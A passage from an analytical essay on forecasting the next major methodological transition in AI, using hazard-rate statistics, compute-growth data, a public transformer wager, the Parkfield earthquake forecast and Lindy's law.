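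The opposite bias also affects recent years, because people remember them in more detail. Morris's examples of smaller advances include one for each year from 2022 to 2025, such as a faster way to use memory and a new training algorithm. Few people could list yearly advances for the 1990s. Alexander's list has one entry for the 1950s but separate entries for RLHF in 2022 and reasoning training in 2024, although both apply reinforcement learning to a pre-trained language model. A historian in 2060 might well merge them. Alexander's dates since 2010 would then be 2010, 2017 and 2022. The gaps would be seven and five years, and most of the recent acceleration would disappear.

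### The Median Group's count of insights

A long list with a fixed threshold avoids some of these problems, since no single disputed event can change the trend. The Median Group's timeline of insights goes back to Han Dynasty China, according to *More Insight Timelines*. A list can get this long when it includes everything that current AI depends on. For its forecasting model, the group used only discoveries that it judged at least as significant as the LSTM.

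The model forecasts artificial general intelligence, not the next driver. It assumes that AI advances by accumulating insights, defined as advances in understanding that improve performance without using more resources. According to a review by Epoch AI, the model first fits a straight line to the number of insights since 1945. Users then supply a probability distribution for the fraction of necessary insights that researchers have already found, or choose a Pareto distribution. Extending the line into the future turns that distribution into a probability for each year. Epoch AI reports a 4% chance by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median beyond the year 3000.

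These low numbers are easier to understand with Cotton-Barratt's formula from the theory of a single hard problem. If the number of insights has grown steadily from near zero in 1945, and the total needed follows a Pareto distribution with exponent α, the chance of success within t years of 2018 is

1 − (73 / (73 + t))^α

where 73 is the number of years from 1945 to 2018. An α of 0.22 gives 3%, 8% and 15% for the three dates, close to the published figures. It means that each doubling of the stock of insights brings only a 14% chance of success. Since the stock grows in a straight line, the first doubling takes until 2091 and the next takes twice as long.

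Both assumptions affect the forecast, but the assumption that insights accumulate in a straight line matters more over the next few decades. If the stock of insights doubled every ten years instead, the same α would give a 37% chance by 2048. Epoch AI notes that the straight line could be too optimistic if researchers have already found the easy insights, or too pessimistic if growing investment speeds up discovery. In the review, Epoch AI's staff gave the model only 3% of the total weight across five forecasting models.

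Another problem is that the list's compilers worked backwards from the AI of 2018, so it leaves out research that seemed just as important at the time but led nowhere. It may also omit recent insights whose importance wasn't yet clear, which would flatten the end of the curve and could hide a real acceleration.

### Research effort over the same years

The hazard formula requires yearly effort, E, as well as dates. The measure of effort with the best records is training computation, which has grown 4.4-fold a year for notable AI models since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a growth rate of fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four to six.

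The table converts each series into the continuous growth rate g from the formula, which is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple.

| Measure of effort | Yearly multiple | g |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training computation, notable models since 2010 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Training computation, frontier language models since 2020 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Cost of training | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4 | 1.4 |
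| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3 | 1.1 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| AI's share of computer-science papers, 2017–2025 | 1.04 | 0.04 |

Spending grows more slowly than computation because chips get cheaper. Performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Combined with 3.5-fold annual growth in spending, that implies about 5.2-fold annual growth in computation, close to the growth in training computation. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

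None of these series measures the search for new drivers. The training computation series covers the largest runs, which mostly use methods that developers already trust. A laboratory's total spending on computing probably includes serving customers as well as research. Computation used for experiments would be a better measure, but it is only one part of these totals, and its share may change from year to year.

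The number of researchers has grown far more slowly. Lu and colleagues found that AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025. If the total number of computer-science papers doubled over those eight years, which is an assumption and not a figure from their study, AI papers grew about 13% a year. Their definition of AI is broad, so most of these papers have little to do with finding a successor to the current driver.

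The value of c that the formula implies depends on which series measures effort. With λ and φ both equal to 1, the hazard is c × g. A true rate of 0.2 a year, close to the rate from Morris's list, implies that c is about 0.13 if training computation is the right measure. In the second version of Cotton-Barratt's model, this corresponds to believing that success needs at most about 1,800 times the effort so far, compared with twelve times in the earlier example. If papers are the right measure and grow 13% a year, the same rate implies that c is about 1.6. That is impossible in Kortum's model of a single line of research, where c is the share of records large enough to count as transitions and so cannot exceed 1. Either the field contains several independent lines of research, or extra effort matters more than lost easy ideas, or papers are a poor measure of effort.

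Training computation has grown much more steadily than transitions have occurred. At 4.4-fold a year, it grew about 1,600-fold between 2012 and 2017, and again between 2017 and 2022, but only about 20-fold between 2022 and 2024. On Morris's dates, the last transition needed far less growth than the two before it, but if RLHF doesn't count as a transition, the last one needed more. Disagreement about which events to count therefore affects any measure of the effort between transitions.

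The growth in effort may soon slow. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded faster, partly by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI points out that once the leading laboratories hold most of that supply, their growth will depend on total chip production. Production would then have to accelerate for them to keep up their current pace, and AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. A slowdown would help more in estimating the exponents than another few years of steady growth, but it would come too late for a forecast made now.

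### A wager on the transformer

A public bet shows how hard it is to define a transition precisely, even for experts. Rush bet Jonathan Frankle, then a Harvard professor, that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like model" would no longer hold the state of the art on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing.

The wager's date is clear, but it is unclear which systems count as "Transformer-like". In the CS224U podcast, the host asked about diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. Rush described Google's Imagen as mostly a transformer that reads the text, with a diffusion model on top, and was not sure whether such a system would count. Similar questions came up on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market that copies the wager. One trader asked about mixtures of experts, which send each word to a few specialised parts of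 the network. Another trader reported that Rush had said such a model counts as a transformer if the experts are transformers. There is no such ruling on a question about Jamba, which combines transformer layers with state-space layers. State-space layers keep a running summary of the text, much as a recurrent network does, but are easier to train in parallel.

Later markets were meant to be more exact. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* requires the successor to differ from the transformer at least as much as the transformer differs from recurrent networks. If the result is too close to call, the transformer wins. That rule suits the question, because a tie means that nothing has clearly replaced the transformer. However, somebody still has to judge how different two architectures are.

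Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* replaces that judgement with a measurement. It counts a model as a transformer if the model moves information between positions in the text mainly through attention. Anyone who knows the architecture could check this, and it settles how to classify most hybrids. But the definition includes linear attention, a variant that needs less computation, and some state-space models can be rewritten mathematically as linear attention. A close relative of S4, the state-space model that prompted Rush's bet, could therefore score best on every benchmark and still count as a transformer.

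The definitions probably affect the prices. The market that copies the wager has traded at 64%, while the one with the tie rule reached 97%, even though its date is a year earlier. The extra year explains some of the difference, and the two prices may have been recorded at different times, but traders on the first market also have to guess how the parties will treat hybrids. The forecast on the similar Metaculus question was 98%. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* has a price of 15%, but only six people have traded on it.

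By early December 2026, no rival architecture had publicly displaced the transformer, and Rush had already expected in 2022 to lose. Rush argued that companies training very large models have to plan years ahead, so they avoid major changes even if a better architecture exists. Hardware makers then design chips for the transformer, making it even harder to replace. This contradicts Alexander's expectation that laboratories could scale up a new method quickly because they already have the computing power. Although they do have it, they have more to lose from a failed run than they did in 2017.

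The wager also shows that the number of transitions depends heavily on what is being replaced. While preparing a talk in 2022, Rush concluded that the transformer's core structure had not changed in any important way in five years, and that the innovations had been in datasets, pre-training and various extensions. Counting architectures therefore gives no transitions since 2017, whereas Morris counts two.

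To make a driver's arrival checkable, a forecaster could choose a capability index in advance and date the transition to the first release after which, for at least a year, every model that sets a new high uses the new method. On the combined scale of Ho and colleagues, this rule would date reasoning training to September 2024. Because every leading model might also adopt the same minor improvement, the rule should also require that models with the method improve much faster than models without it. Reasoning models meet this second condition on Epoch AI's index, where their frontier has risen more than twice as fast as that of other models. Earlier transitions are harder to test because no comparable index existed in 2012 or 2017. The rule is also hard to apply to closed models, since their developers may not reveal which methods they used.

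### Candidate successors at the end of 2026

Reasoning training was a little over two years old in December 2026, and none of the lists includes a later transition. Researchers have named several possible successors, which differ in what they would replace.

Some people expect a new architecture. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as betting on one that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. Dubach also points to proofs that some of the transformer's weaknesses are structural. The best known is that standard attention compares every position with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. A 2022 proof shows that no algorithm can avoid this if a common conjecture in computer science is true. Such limits give laboratories a reason to look for a replacement,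 but a better architecture may not exist.

World models would change what a system learns to predict. They learn how an environment changes, including in response to actions. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued for them. Alexander describes him as accepting deep learning but expecting general intelligence to come from something other than language models. Morris has a related idea about training data and names video and robots as the most likely new sources. Video contains information about physics that text mostly lacks, and people upload far more video than they write text, but training on video at scale needs more efficient models or more computing power.

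Continual learning would let a model keep learning from its work after release, as an employee does. Today's models mostly start each task with the same weights. In a 2025 essay on AI timelines, Dwarkesh Patel treated the lack of continual learning as a major obstacle to replacing human workers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, expects that deep learning will have to be combined with other methods. Dhar similarly suggests that AI may need to combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of earlier systems to become trustworthy.

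Most of these could become the next driver without affecting the wager. A world model can be a transformer trained on video, and continual learning could be a new way to update a transformer's weights.

Knowing that candidates exist does little to help predict when one will succeed. S4 looked promising enough in 2022 for Rush to bet on it, and its descendants now appear as layers in hybrid models, but none has become the leading approach. Chain-of-thought prompting, by contrast, went from a way of writing prompts to the basis of the leading models in under three years.

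## What a handful of transitions can identify

No successor to reasoning training has arrived yet, so any estimate of the hazard rate has to rely on the few transitions on record. These are enough to estimate a rough average, but they are weak evidence on whether the rate is rising and almost none on how it responds to research effort.

### A five-event record

One reasonable list of transitions is deep learning in 2012, the transformer in 2017, large-scale pre-training in 2020, RLHF in 2022 and reasoning training in 2024. People dispute several entries, so the list is only an illustration. The calculations below place each event at the start of its year and cover the 16 years from the start of 2010 to the start of 2026.

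Five events in 16 years give an estimated rate of 0.31 a year, with an exact 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.73. At a constant rate of 0.10 a year, a 16-year record would contain five or more events only 2.5% of the time, and at 0.73 it would contain five or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Every rate in between is compatible with the record. The chance of a transition within five years is 79% at the central estimate, but it ranges from 40% at the bottom of the interval to 97% at the top.

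The gaps between the events are five, three, two and two years, which is not regular enough to rule out a constant-rate Poisson process. Their standard deviation is 47% of their mean, whereas the waits in a long Poisson record have a standard deviation equal to their mean. However, *Recurrence Statistics of Great Earthquakes* (2013) points out that the expected variance of waiting times, relative to the mean, is lower when a record contains few events, even if the events are random. Four gaps from a constant-rate Poisson process would be at least as even as these about 11% of the time.

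### Testing for a trend

The standard check for a rising or falling rate is the Laplace test. If the rate is constant, each event is equally likely to fall anywhere in the window, so the average date should be close to the middle. For n events at times t₁ to tₙ in a window of length T, the test statistic is

z = (average of the tᵢ − T/2) / (T / √(12n))

and under a constant rate it behaves roughly like a draw from a standard normal distribution. A positive value points to a rising rate. Lindqvist (2014), in *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis*, works through equally small cases, including a machine with three failures in 20 units of time, for which z is 0.40.

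In the five-event record, the average event comes 9 years into the window, one year after its midpoint. The denominator is 2.07, so z is 0.48. A constant rate produces a z at least this far from zero 63% of the time.

A better test would not help much. *Tests For An Increasing Trend In The Intensity Of A Poisson Process* compared six tests by simulation, and the Laplace test was one of the two best. The problem is that there are too few events. Even if the hazard had doubled every seven years since 2010, only about 15% of five-event records would show a z above 1.96, the usual threshold for significance. Lindqvist adds that the test can miss a rate that falls and then rises, because early and late events balance each other around the midpoint.

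A fitted trend supports the same conclusion. If the hazard changes by a constant percentage each year, the best fit is growth of 4.7% a year, with a 95% interval from a 14% decline to 25% growth (all continuous rates). The record is therefore compatible with anything from a hazard that halves about every five years to one that doubles about every three.

To relate this trend to research effort, a forecaster needs the growth rate of effort, g. Suppose effort grew at a continuous rate of 0.3 a year, or 35% compounded. In the formula from economic theory, h = c × E^λ × K^(−φ), steady growth in effort makes the hazard grow at g × (λ − φ). Dividing the trend of 0.047 by 0.3 gives a net elasticity, λ − φ, of 0.16. The interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.8, which includes zero.

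It doesn't include 1, which is the value if the hazard is strictly proportional to effort and past work uses nothing up. At that value, the hazard would have grown 120-fold over the window, and most transitions would have come near the end. The expected average date would be late 2022, but the actual average is the start of 2019. The same kind of test gives a z of −2.8. With so few events, the normal approximation exaggerates the mismatch, but an exact calculation still gives only a 0.9% chance of an average date this early.

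### Adding, dropping and moving events

The record could easily have been slightly different. Each row of the table below shows the same calculations after one change to the record, with effort again growing at 0.3 a year.

| Change to the record | Rate per year (95% interval) | Laplace z | λ − φ | z if λ − φ were 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.31 (0.10–0.73) | 0.48 | 0.16 | −2.8 |
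| Add an event in 2025 | 0.38 (0.14–0.82) | 1.06 | 0.33 | −2.3 |
| Add an event in 2014 | 0.38 (0.14–0.82) | 0.09 | 0.03 | −3.8 |
| Drop RLHF | 0.25 (0.07–0.64) | 0.11 | 0.04 | −3.0 |
| Date RLHF and reasoning by first publication, 2017 and 2022 | 0.31 (0.10–0.73) | −0.19 | −0.06 | −3.9 |
| Extend the window to the end of 2026, with no new event | 0.29 (0.10–0.69) | 0.23 | 0.07 | −3.5 |
| Start the window in 2012 and leave out the 2012 event | 0.29 (0.08–0.73) | 0.87 | 0.37 | −1.5 |

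No single change to the data produces a significant trend, but several shift the estimate substantially relative to its size. Adding one event in 2025, which historians might yet recognise, would double the estimated elasticity. Adding a year without an event would cut it by more than half, and dating two methods by their publication would make it negative.

The case against a strictly proportional response looks stronger, since it holds under the first five changes, but the last row shows that it depends heavily on the 2012 event. If the hazard had grown in proportion to effort since 2010, less than 1% of the window's transitions would have come in its first two years, so an event in 2012 would be very surprising. However, nothing special happened in 2010, and a forecaster could instead start the clock at the first transition and so not count it. This gives a z of −1.5, which is no longer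 strong evidence against proportionality.

The choice of growth rate, g, matters even more, because the elasticity is the trend in the hazard divided by g, and the trend comes from the dates alone. The table uses two growth rates from the dated record alongside the illustrative 0.3. The figure for papers depends on an assumption about how fast computer science as a whole has grown.

| Measure of effort | g | λ − φ (95% interval) | z if λ − φ were 1 |
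| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI papers | 0.13 | 0.36 (−1.1 to 1.9) | −0.9 |
| Illustrative value | 0.3 | 0.16 (−0.5 to 0.8) | −2.8 |
| Training computation | 1.5 | 0.03 (−0.1 to 0.2) | below −20 |

The record is entirely compatible with a hazard proportional to effort if effort is measured in papers, but not even close if it is measured in training computation. If computation drives discovery, then either extra computation has helped very little or the loss of easy ideas has cancelled nearly all of its effect. If researchers drive discovery, we can conclude almost nothing. We can't tell from the five dates which of these inputs drives discovery.

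### Why the two claims cannot be separated

Even a precise estimate of λ − φ would not answer the original question, because it gives neither exponent on its own. While effort grows at a steady rate, yearly effort, E, and cumulative effort, K, grow together so closely that the data can't separate their effects, a problem called collinearity.

Two forecasters can both accept the estimate of 0.16, with g at 0.3, and still choose different values for λ and φ. The first thinks effort barely matters and ideas don't get harder to find, so λ is 0.16 and φ is zero. The second thinks the hazard is proportional to effort but ideas get much harder to find, so λ is 1 and φ is 0.84. Their models fit the past equally well, put the hazard at 0.45 a year at the start of 2026, and make the same predictions as long as effort keeps growing at 0.3 a year. If effort levelled off instead, the first forecaster's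 hazard would stay at 0.45, while the second's would drop to 0.21 within five years. They would disagree most about the effect of a slowdown or a surge in research, which a policymaker or investor would want to know.

In practice, effort has not grown at a steady rate, and any change in the growth rate separates E from K a little. Suppose that growth had sped up from 0.2 to 0.4 a year in 2018. K would lag behind E, so the ratio E/K would nearly double by 2026. The hazard would also nearly double if λ and φ were both 1, but would not change if both were 0. Because the interval for the average rate spans a factor of seven, a twofold change within the window would be too small to detect.

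The same difficulty affects the separate inputs to research. Staff, spending and computation have all risen since 2010, and so have the quantity of data online and the number of people who use AI. A forecaster who fitted any one of these series to the five dates would get a positive or negative elasticity, as would one who used the calendar year, which is not a research input. Five dates are too few to estimate the coefficients of a regression that includes several of these series together.

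If AI systems come to do the research themselves, the two effects will be even harder to tell apart. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, start from a standard equation for research output:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, and β measures how fast improvements get harder to find as quality rises. It plays much the same role as φ, although it applies to the level reached and not to the effort spent. Under full automation, the research workforce consists of AI systems, so effort is proportional to quality. Substituting E = kA leaves

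dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where only the difference between λ and β remains. In the historical record, effort and its accumulated results merely happened to grow together. In this equation they are the same quantity, so no length of record would separate them.

### A feedback process with random arrivals

Li and colleagues turn that equation into a random process. Improvements arrive one at a time, and each multiplies software quality, A, by 1 + h. The waiting time until the next improvement is exponentially distributed with a rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so each improvement multiplies the arrival rate by (1 + h)^(λ−β).

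If λ is greater than β, the expected waits shrink by a constant factor, and infinitely many improvements fit into a finite time. Li and colleagues call this an explosion and prove that, in the model, it is certain if λ is greater than β and never happens otherwise, so randomness affects only its date. They illustrate this with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, central estimates from a 2026 Cambridge working paper, which means each doubling of quality raises the arrival rate by 31%. Starting from a pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, the explosion comes after 19 months on average if each improvement doubles quality, with a 90% range of 10 to 32 months. If each improvement is only 1%, the range narrows to between 15.5 and 18 months, because the random variation in many small waits averages out.

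Li and colleagues stress that these are properties of the equation, not forecasts. They also show that the model no longer produces infinite progress if improvements take any fixed time to deploy. For forecasting new drivers, the more useful result concerns how many arrivals an observer needs to distinguish acceleration from a steady rate.

The observer compares two hypotheses. Under the first, arrivals come at a constant rate. Under the second, every arrival multiplies the rate by the same known factor, whose natural logarithm is ℓ. The observer knows the starting rate, sees the first n waits exactly and then decides once. For both kinds of error to stay at or below 5%, the number of arrivals has to be about

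n ≈ 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3)

By the kth wait, the logarithm of the rate has drifted by k × ℓ, and the evidence from that wait grows with the square of the drift. The total evidence over n waits is therefore proportional to ℓ² × n³, so the n needed to reach a fixed amount of evidence is proportional to 1/ℓ^(2/3). Because later waits are far more informative than early ones, the required n rises more slowly than the acceleration shrinks.

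If the rate doubles with each event, ℓ is 0.69 and the formula gives 4.1 events, while an exact calculation gives five. If the rate rises by a fifth with each event, ℓ is 0.18 and the formula gives 9.9, while the exact requirement is about 11. The formula becomes accurate as ℓ shrinks towards zero and the number of events grows, but it is slightly too low at the sizes that matter here. Li and colleagues computed exact sizes for four cases, and in one of them the formula gives 7.6 where the observer needs nine.

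This test is about as favourable to the observer as a test can be, so five AI transitions may be too few to detect even the faster acceleration, though they seem just enough by the formula. Nobody knows AI's starting rate. Li and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that an observer who has to estimate the rate would need about 1.59 times as many events, which would raise the formula's figures to about 6.5 and 16. They do prove that if nobody specifies the size of the acceleration in advance, no test with a fixed number of events can guarantee a useful error rate, because a small enough acceleration looks the same as none. The 5% error rate also doesn't apply if the observer repeats the test after every new event.

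Li and colleagues also give a formula that compares the two hypotheses using only the relative lengths of the waits, so the unknown starting rate isn't needed. Counting from 2010, the waits in AI's record are two, five, three, two and two years. A constant rate is 3.5 times as likely to produce this record as a rate that doubles with each event. A rate that rises by a fifth with each event is 1.06 times as likely to produce it as a constant rate, which is practically no evidence either way. Yet after five events, such a rise would have multiplied the hazard by 2.5, a large change that a forecaster could not detect from this record.

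### The Parkfield earthquake forecast

A renewal model can make a short record look much more informative than it is. The best-known example comes from Parkfield, on the San Andreas fault. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 21.9 years apart. In 1985, Bakun and Lindh forecast in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* that the next one would come around January 1988, with a 95% interval of 5.2 years either side.

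The two sides of the fault move past each other at a nearly constant rate, so stress builds up steadily until the fault slips. This gave a physical reason to expect earthquakes at regular intervals, but the 1934 earthquake came a decade too early. Bakun and Lindh proposed that a smaller shock had set it off before the stress reached its limit, and they left 1934 out of the calculation. They then counted the 44 years from 1922 to 1966 as two normal intervals. A straight line fitted the remaining five dates very well, which is why the forecast window was so narrow.

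A much more cautious note at the end of their paper calls the significance of the 95% interval "extremely limited", because a line through five points leaves only three degrees of freedom. Another method gave a 67% chance of an earthquake by spring 1993, and a constant-rate Poisson process gave 31%. Public discussion was mostly about the 95% figure. The US Geological Survey and the state of California each put $1 million into instruments around the town.

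The window closed without an earthquake. It finally came on 28 September 2004, almost 12 years late.

Critics had identified the main error before then. Savage (1991), in *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*, calculated that without the special explanation for 1934, the forecast would have given about a 60% chance for 1985 to 1993, plus or minus 20 points. *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (Savage, 1993) objects that Bakun and Lindh had ignored simpler explanations that kept all six dates. An official review in 1994, USGS's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond*, reached a similar conclusion. The interval covered the scatter of the dates around the assumed model, but not the chance that the model was wrong. By then, most estimates of the probability were about 10% a year. At that rate, the chance of waiting almost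 12 more years is nearly 30%, so the delay was unremarkable.

The regularity at Parkfield may still have been real. If earthquakes arrived completely at random, five intervals would be as even as the original ones, with 1934 included, only about 1.5% of the time. But that figure overstates the evidence for regularity if scientists picked Parkfield out from many faults because it looked regular. Jackson and Kagan (2006) argue more broadly, in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, that the evidence for regular, near-identical earthquakes rests largely on selected data. Even if the hazard at Parkfield does rise with time, that is a much weaker claim than a predicted date accurate to within five years.

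The 2004 earthquake added a sixth interval, of 38 years. In *Updating Seismic Hazard at Parkfield*, González, Gómez and Pacheco show that it raised the average interval to 24.6 years and increased the relative spread. They fitted five renewal models, including the Weibull, to the six intervals, and all five matched the data to within eight percentage points. Twenty-five years after an earthquake, the chance of another is between 8.5% and 10% a year in all five models. But for very long waits, the yearly chance falls towards zero in the lognormal model, climbs towards 100% in the Weibull model, and levels off at 13%, 26% or 38% in the other three. None of the six intervals is long enough to show which model is right. According to Hearn's *The next M6 Parkfield Earthquake* (2026), scientists were still preparing for the next earthquake there as of August 2026.

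AI's record has fewer intervals than Parkfield's and no equivalent of steadily accumulating stress, but the same method still produces confident forecasts from it. Matching a Weibull distribution to the mean and spread of the four gaps gives a shape parameter of about 2.2, so the fitted hazard rises as the current driver ages. In early December 2026, two and a quarter years after the first reasoning models, this fit gives a 72% chance of a transition within two years, compared with 46% under a constant rate.

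Dropping RLHF from the record leaves gaps of five, three and four years, and the fitted shape jumps to 4.5. The two-year chance falls to 56%, because the average gap is now longer. But if no transition had come by the end of 2030, the chance of one in the following year would be 99% under this version. Someone who dropped RLHF because it didn't seem important enough would be in much the same position as the Parkfield forecasters, because a defensible decision about one event would have produced most of the apparent regularity.

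### Data that would separate the effects

Counting smaller events would make the trend easier to estimate. If researchers could date 100 comparable advances between 2010 and 2026, the 95% interval for λ − φ would narrow from about ±0.65 to about ±0.14, with g at 0.3. Acceleration would also become visible earlier. In the model of Li and colleagues, an observer needs 130 arrivals to detect it if each improves quality by 1%, but only nine if each doubles quality. The 130 small arrivals take 6.6 months on average, which leaves 60% of the expected time to the explosion, while the nine large ones take 17.3 months and leave 9%.

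Small advances are mostly improvements to the current driver, so they are informative about transitions only if the two kinds of event respond to effort in the same way. Kortum's search model suggests they might, because with a Pareto distribution of ideas a fixed share of all records are large advances. The refinements that followed the transformer are a reason for doubt, because they clustered after a single transition. Clustering also means that 100 events contain less information than 100 independent ones. While effort grows steadily, even many small advances measure only the difference between λ and φ.

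Separating the two exponents requires fields with different histories. Suppose two fields spend the same amount on research this year, but one has spent four times as much in the past. If φ is zero, their hazards should be equal. If φ is 1, the hazard of the field with more past spending should be a quarter of the other's. Detecting a fourfold difference with 80% reliability takes about 26 events across the two fields. A long list of innovations could include that many, but there are too few drivers of AI progress. The fields also need to make their discoveries independently, and branches of AI borrow from one another constantly. The transformer came out of work on machine translation and changed most other branches, so counting it once in each branch would count one event several times.

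A sudden change in effort would be the most useful evidence. Suppose a field has spent the same amount every year for 20 years and then doubles its budget. Yearly effort doubles at once, while cumulative effort has barely changed, so the immediate jump in the hazard measures λ. The hazard's path over the following years measures φ. If both exponents were 1, the hazard would double immediately and then fall back to its old level over ten years, as the extra work used up ideas. If φ were zero instead, the hazard would stay doubled.

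The change in spending has to come from outside the research. Funders often spend more because a breakthrough looks close or has just happened, and then the hazard and the budget rise together even if the money has no effect. Much of the growth in AI spending since 2022, for example, was a response to the success of ChatGPT. A chip shortage, or a budget cut made for unrelated political reasons, would be a cleaner test of the money's effect.

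## Forecasts from elapsed time or accumulated effort alone

A forecaster who can't estimate how the hazard responds to effort can still make a forecast from how long the current driver has lasted. The simplest rule is to predict that it will probably last about as long again. More complex versions add a prior belief about how hard a successor is to find, or count research effort instead of years. All of these methods use very little data, so their forecasts depend mostly on their assumptions.

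### Lindy's law

The simplest rule is known as Lindy's law, and the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a well-known argument for it in 1993. Suppose a driver will last T years in total, and the forecaster happens to look at it at a random moment in its life. If it is now t₀ years old, the fraction of its life that has passed, t₀/T, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The driver survives another t years only if T is greater than t₀ + t, which means that the fraction is below t₀/(t₀ + t). Because the fraction is uniform, the probability of this is simply

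P(no successor within t more years) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The hazard is therefore 1/(t₀ + t). For a nine-year-old driver, it is 0.11 a year today and will fall to half that if no successor arrives in the next nine years. As in the economic search models, the hazard falls because each year without a successor is evidence that the driver was hard to replace all along.

Gott's best-known example was the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he visited it in 1969. The formula gives a 75% chance that the wall would fall within the next 24 years, and it fell after 20. This only weakly supports the formula, because many possible outcomes would have fit such a wide range.

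In the Astral Codex Ten post on new paradigms, Scott Alexander applies the law to AI. The transformer and the language models built on it are nine years old, and modern deep learning is 16, counting from 2010. Alexander therefore gives a median wait of nine years for something as revolutionary as the transformer and 16 years for something as revolutionary as deep learning. The probability of arrival reaches 25% after three years in the first case and about five in the second.

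The probability that the wait exceeds t years is t₀/(t₀ + t), where t₀ is the current age. The median wait therefore equals the current age, which is 9 years for the transformer and 16 for deep learning. There is a 25% chance that the wait is less than a third of the current age (3 and 5.3 years) and a 25% chance that it is more than three times the current age (27 and 48 years). The tail is so heavy that the average wait is infinite.

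Alexander's argument depends only on the early part of this distribution. It is aimed at people who dismiss the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) because they think it requires a new paradigm and so must be far away. With a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years, that paradigm is hardly far away. Alexander notes that people who expect language models alone to reach AGI often expect it at around the same time.

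Alexander thinks that growth in the number of AI researchers more than offsets any increase in the difficulty of finding ideas, and he expects AI systems to add to the research effort soon. On this view, the next paradigm should come sooner than Lindy's law predicts, which makes the law "a useful upper bound" on the wait. This conclusion depends on how the forecast accounts for research effort.

Alexander also claims in the same post that leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling language models still produces results, which fits badly with the law. If so, the transformer's nine years are weak evidence that a successor is hard to find, because the organisations best able to find one weren't looking very hard. The hazard would then depend mostly on when scaling stalls, and much less on the transformer's age.

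### Three forecasts for the next three years

Lindy's law gives very different forecasts depending on which driver's age is used. If the driver is the transformer, which is nine years old, the chance of a successor within three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%. If it is reasoning models, which appeared in September 2024 and are taken to be two years old, the chance is 3/(2 + 3), or 60%.

A forecaster could also use the whole five-event record of transitions since 2010. Suppose the hazard is constant but unknown, and the forecaster starts with a standard vague prior that treats every doubling of the rate as equally likely. After n events in T years, the chance of no event in the next t years is

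(T / (T + t))^n

Under one common vague prior, five transitions in 16 years give a (16/19)⁵, or 42%, chance of no transition in the next three years, and so a 58% chance of at least one. Two other common vague priors give 61% and 64% instead of 58%.

When n is 1, this formula is Lindy's law, which in effect treats the driver's age as a record with exactly one event. The three forecasts therefore start from rates of one event in nine years, one in two years and five in 16 years.

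| Evidence | Hazard today | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, nine years old | 0.11 | 25% | 53% |
| Reasoning models, two years old | 0.50 | 60% | 83% |
| Five events in 16 years | 0.31 | 58% | 91% |

The 25% forecast differs from the other two partly because it is for a different event. Something as revolutionary as the transformer should be rarer than a new driver of any size, so a forecaster could give 25% for the first and 60% for the second without contradiction.

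The match between 60% and 58% is a coincidence. If reasoning models were three years old, Lindy's law would give 50%, while the five-event forecast would barely change. The two forecasts also diverge over longer periods, because the Lindy forecast is based on only one event and so changes more with each year that passes without a transition. After three such years, its hazard drops from 0.50 to 0.20, while the five-event hazard drops only from 0.31 to 0.26.

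The five-event forecast is the better of the two for the next driver of any size because it doesn't rest on a single date. It does depend on the disputed list of events, and removing RLHF from that list lowers the forecast from 58% to 50%. If 2026 ends without a transition, the 58% falls to 56%. Both changes are small compared with the 35-point difference between the two Lindy forecasts.

### Laplace's rule and its problem with new things

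Lindy's law also follows from a much older rule. Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that every chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand. After n trials with s successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

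For something that has never happened, s is 0 and the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). The chance that the next k trials all fail is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). If the forecaster divides yearly trials into ever shorter periods, this second chance approaches t₀/(t₀ + t).

In 2021, Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AGI in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. In Davidson's thought experiment, a forecaster goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded the field. Each year the forecaster hears how much research took place and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing about how good AI systems are.

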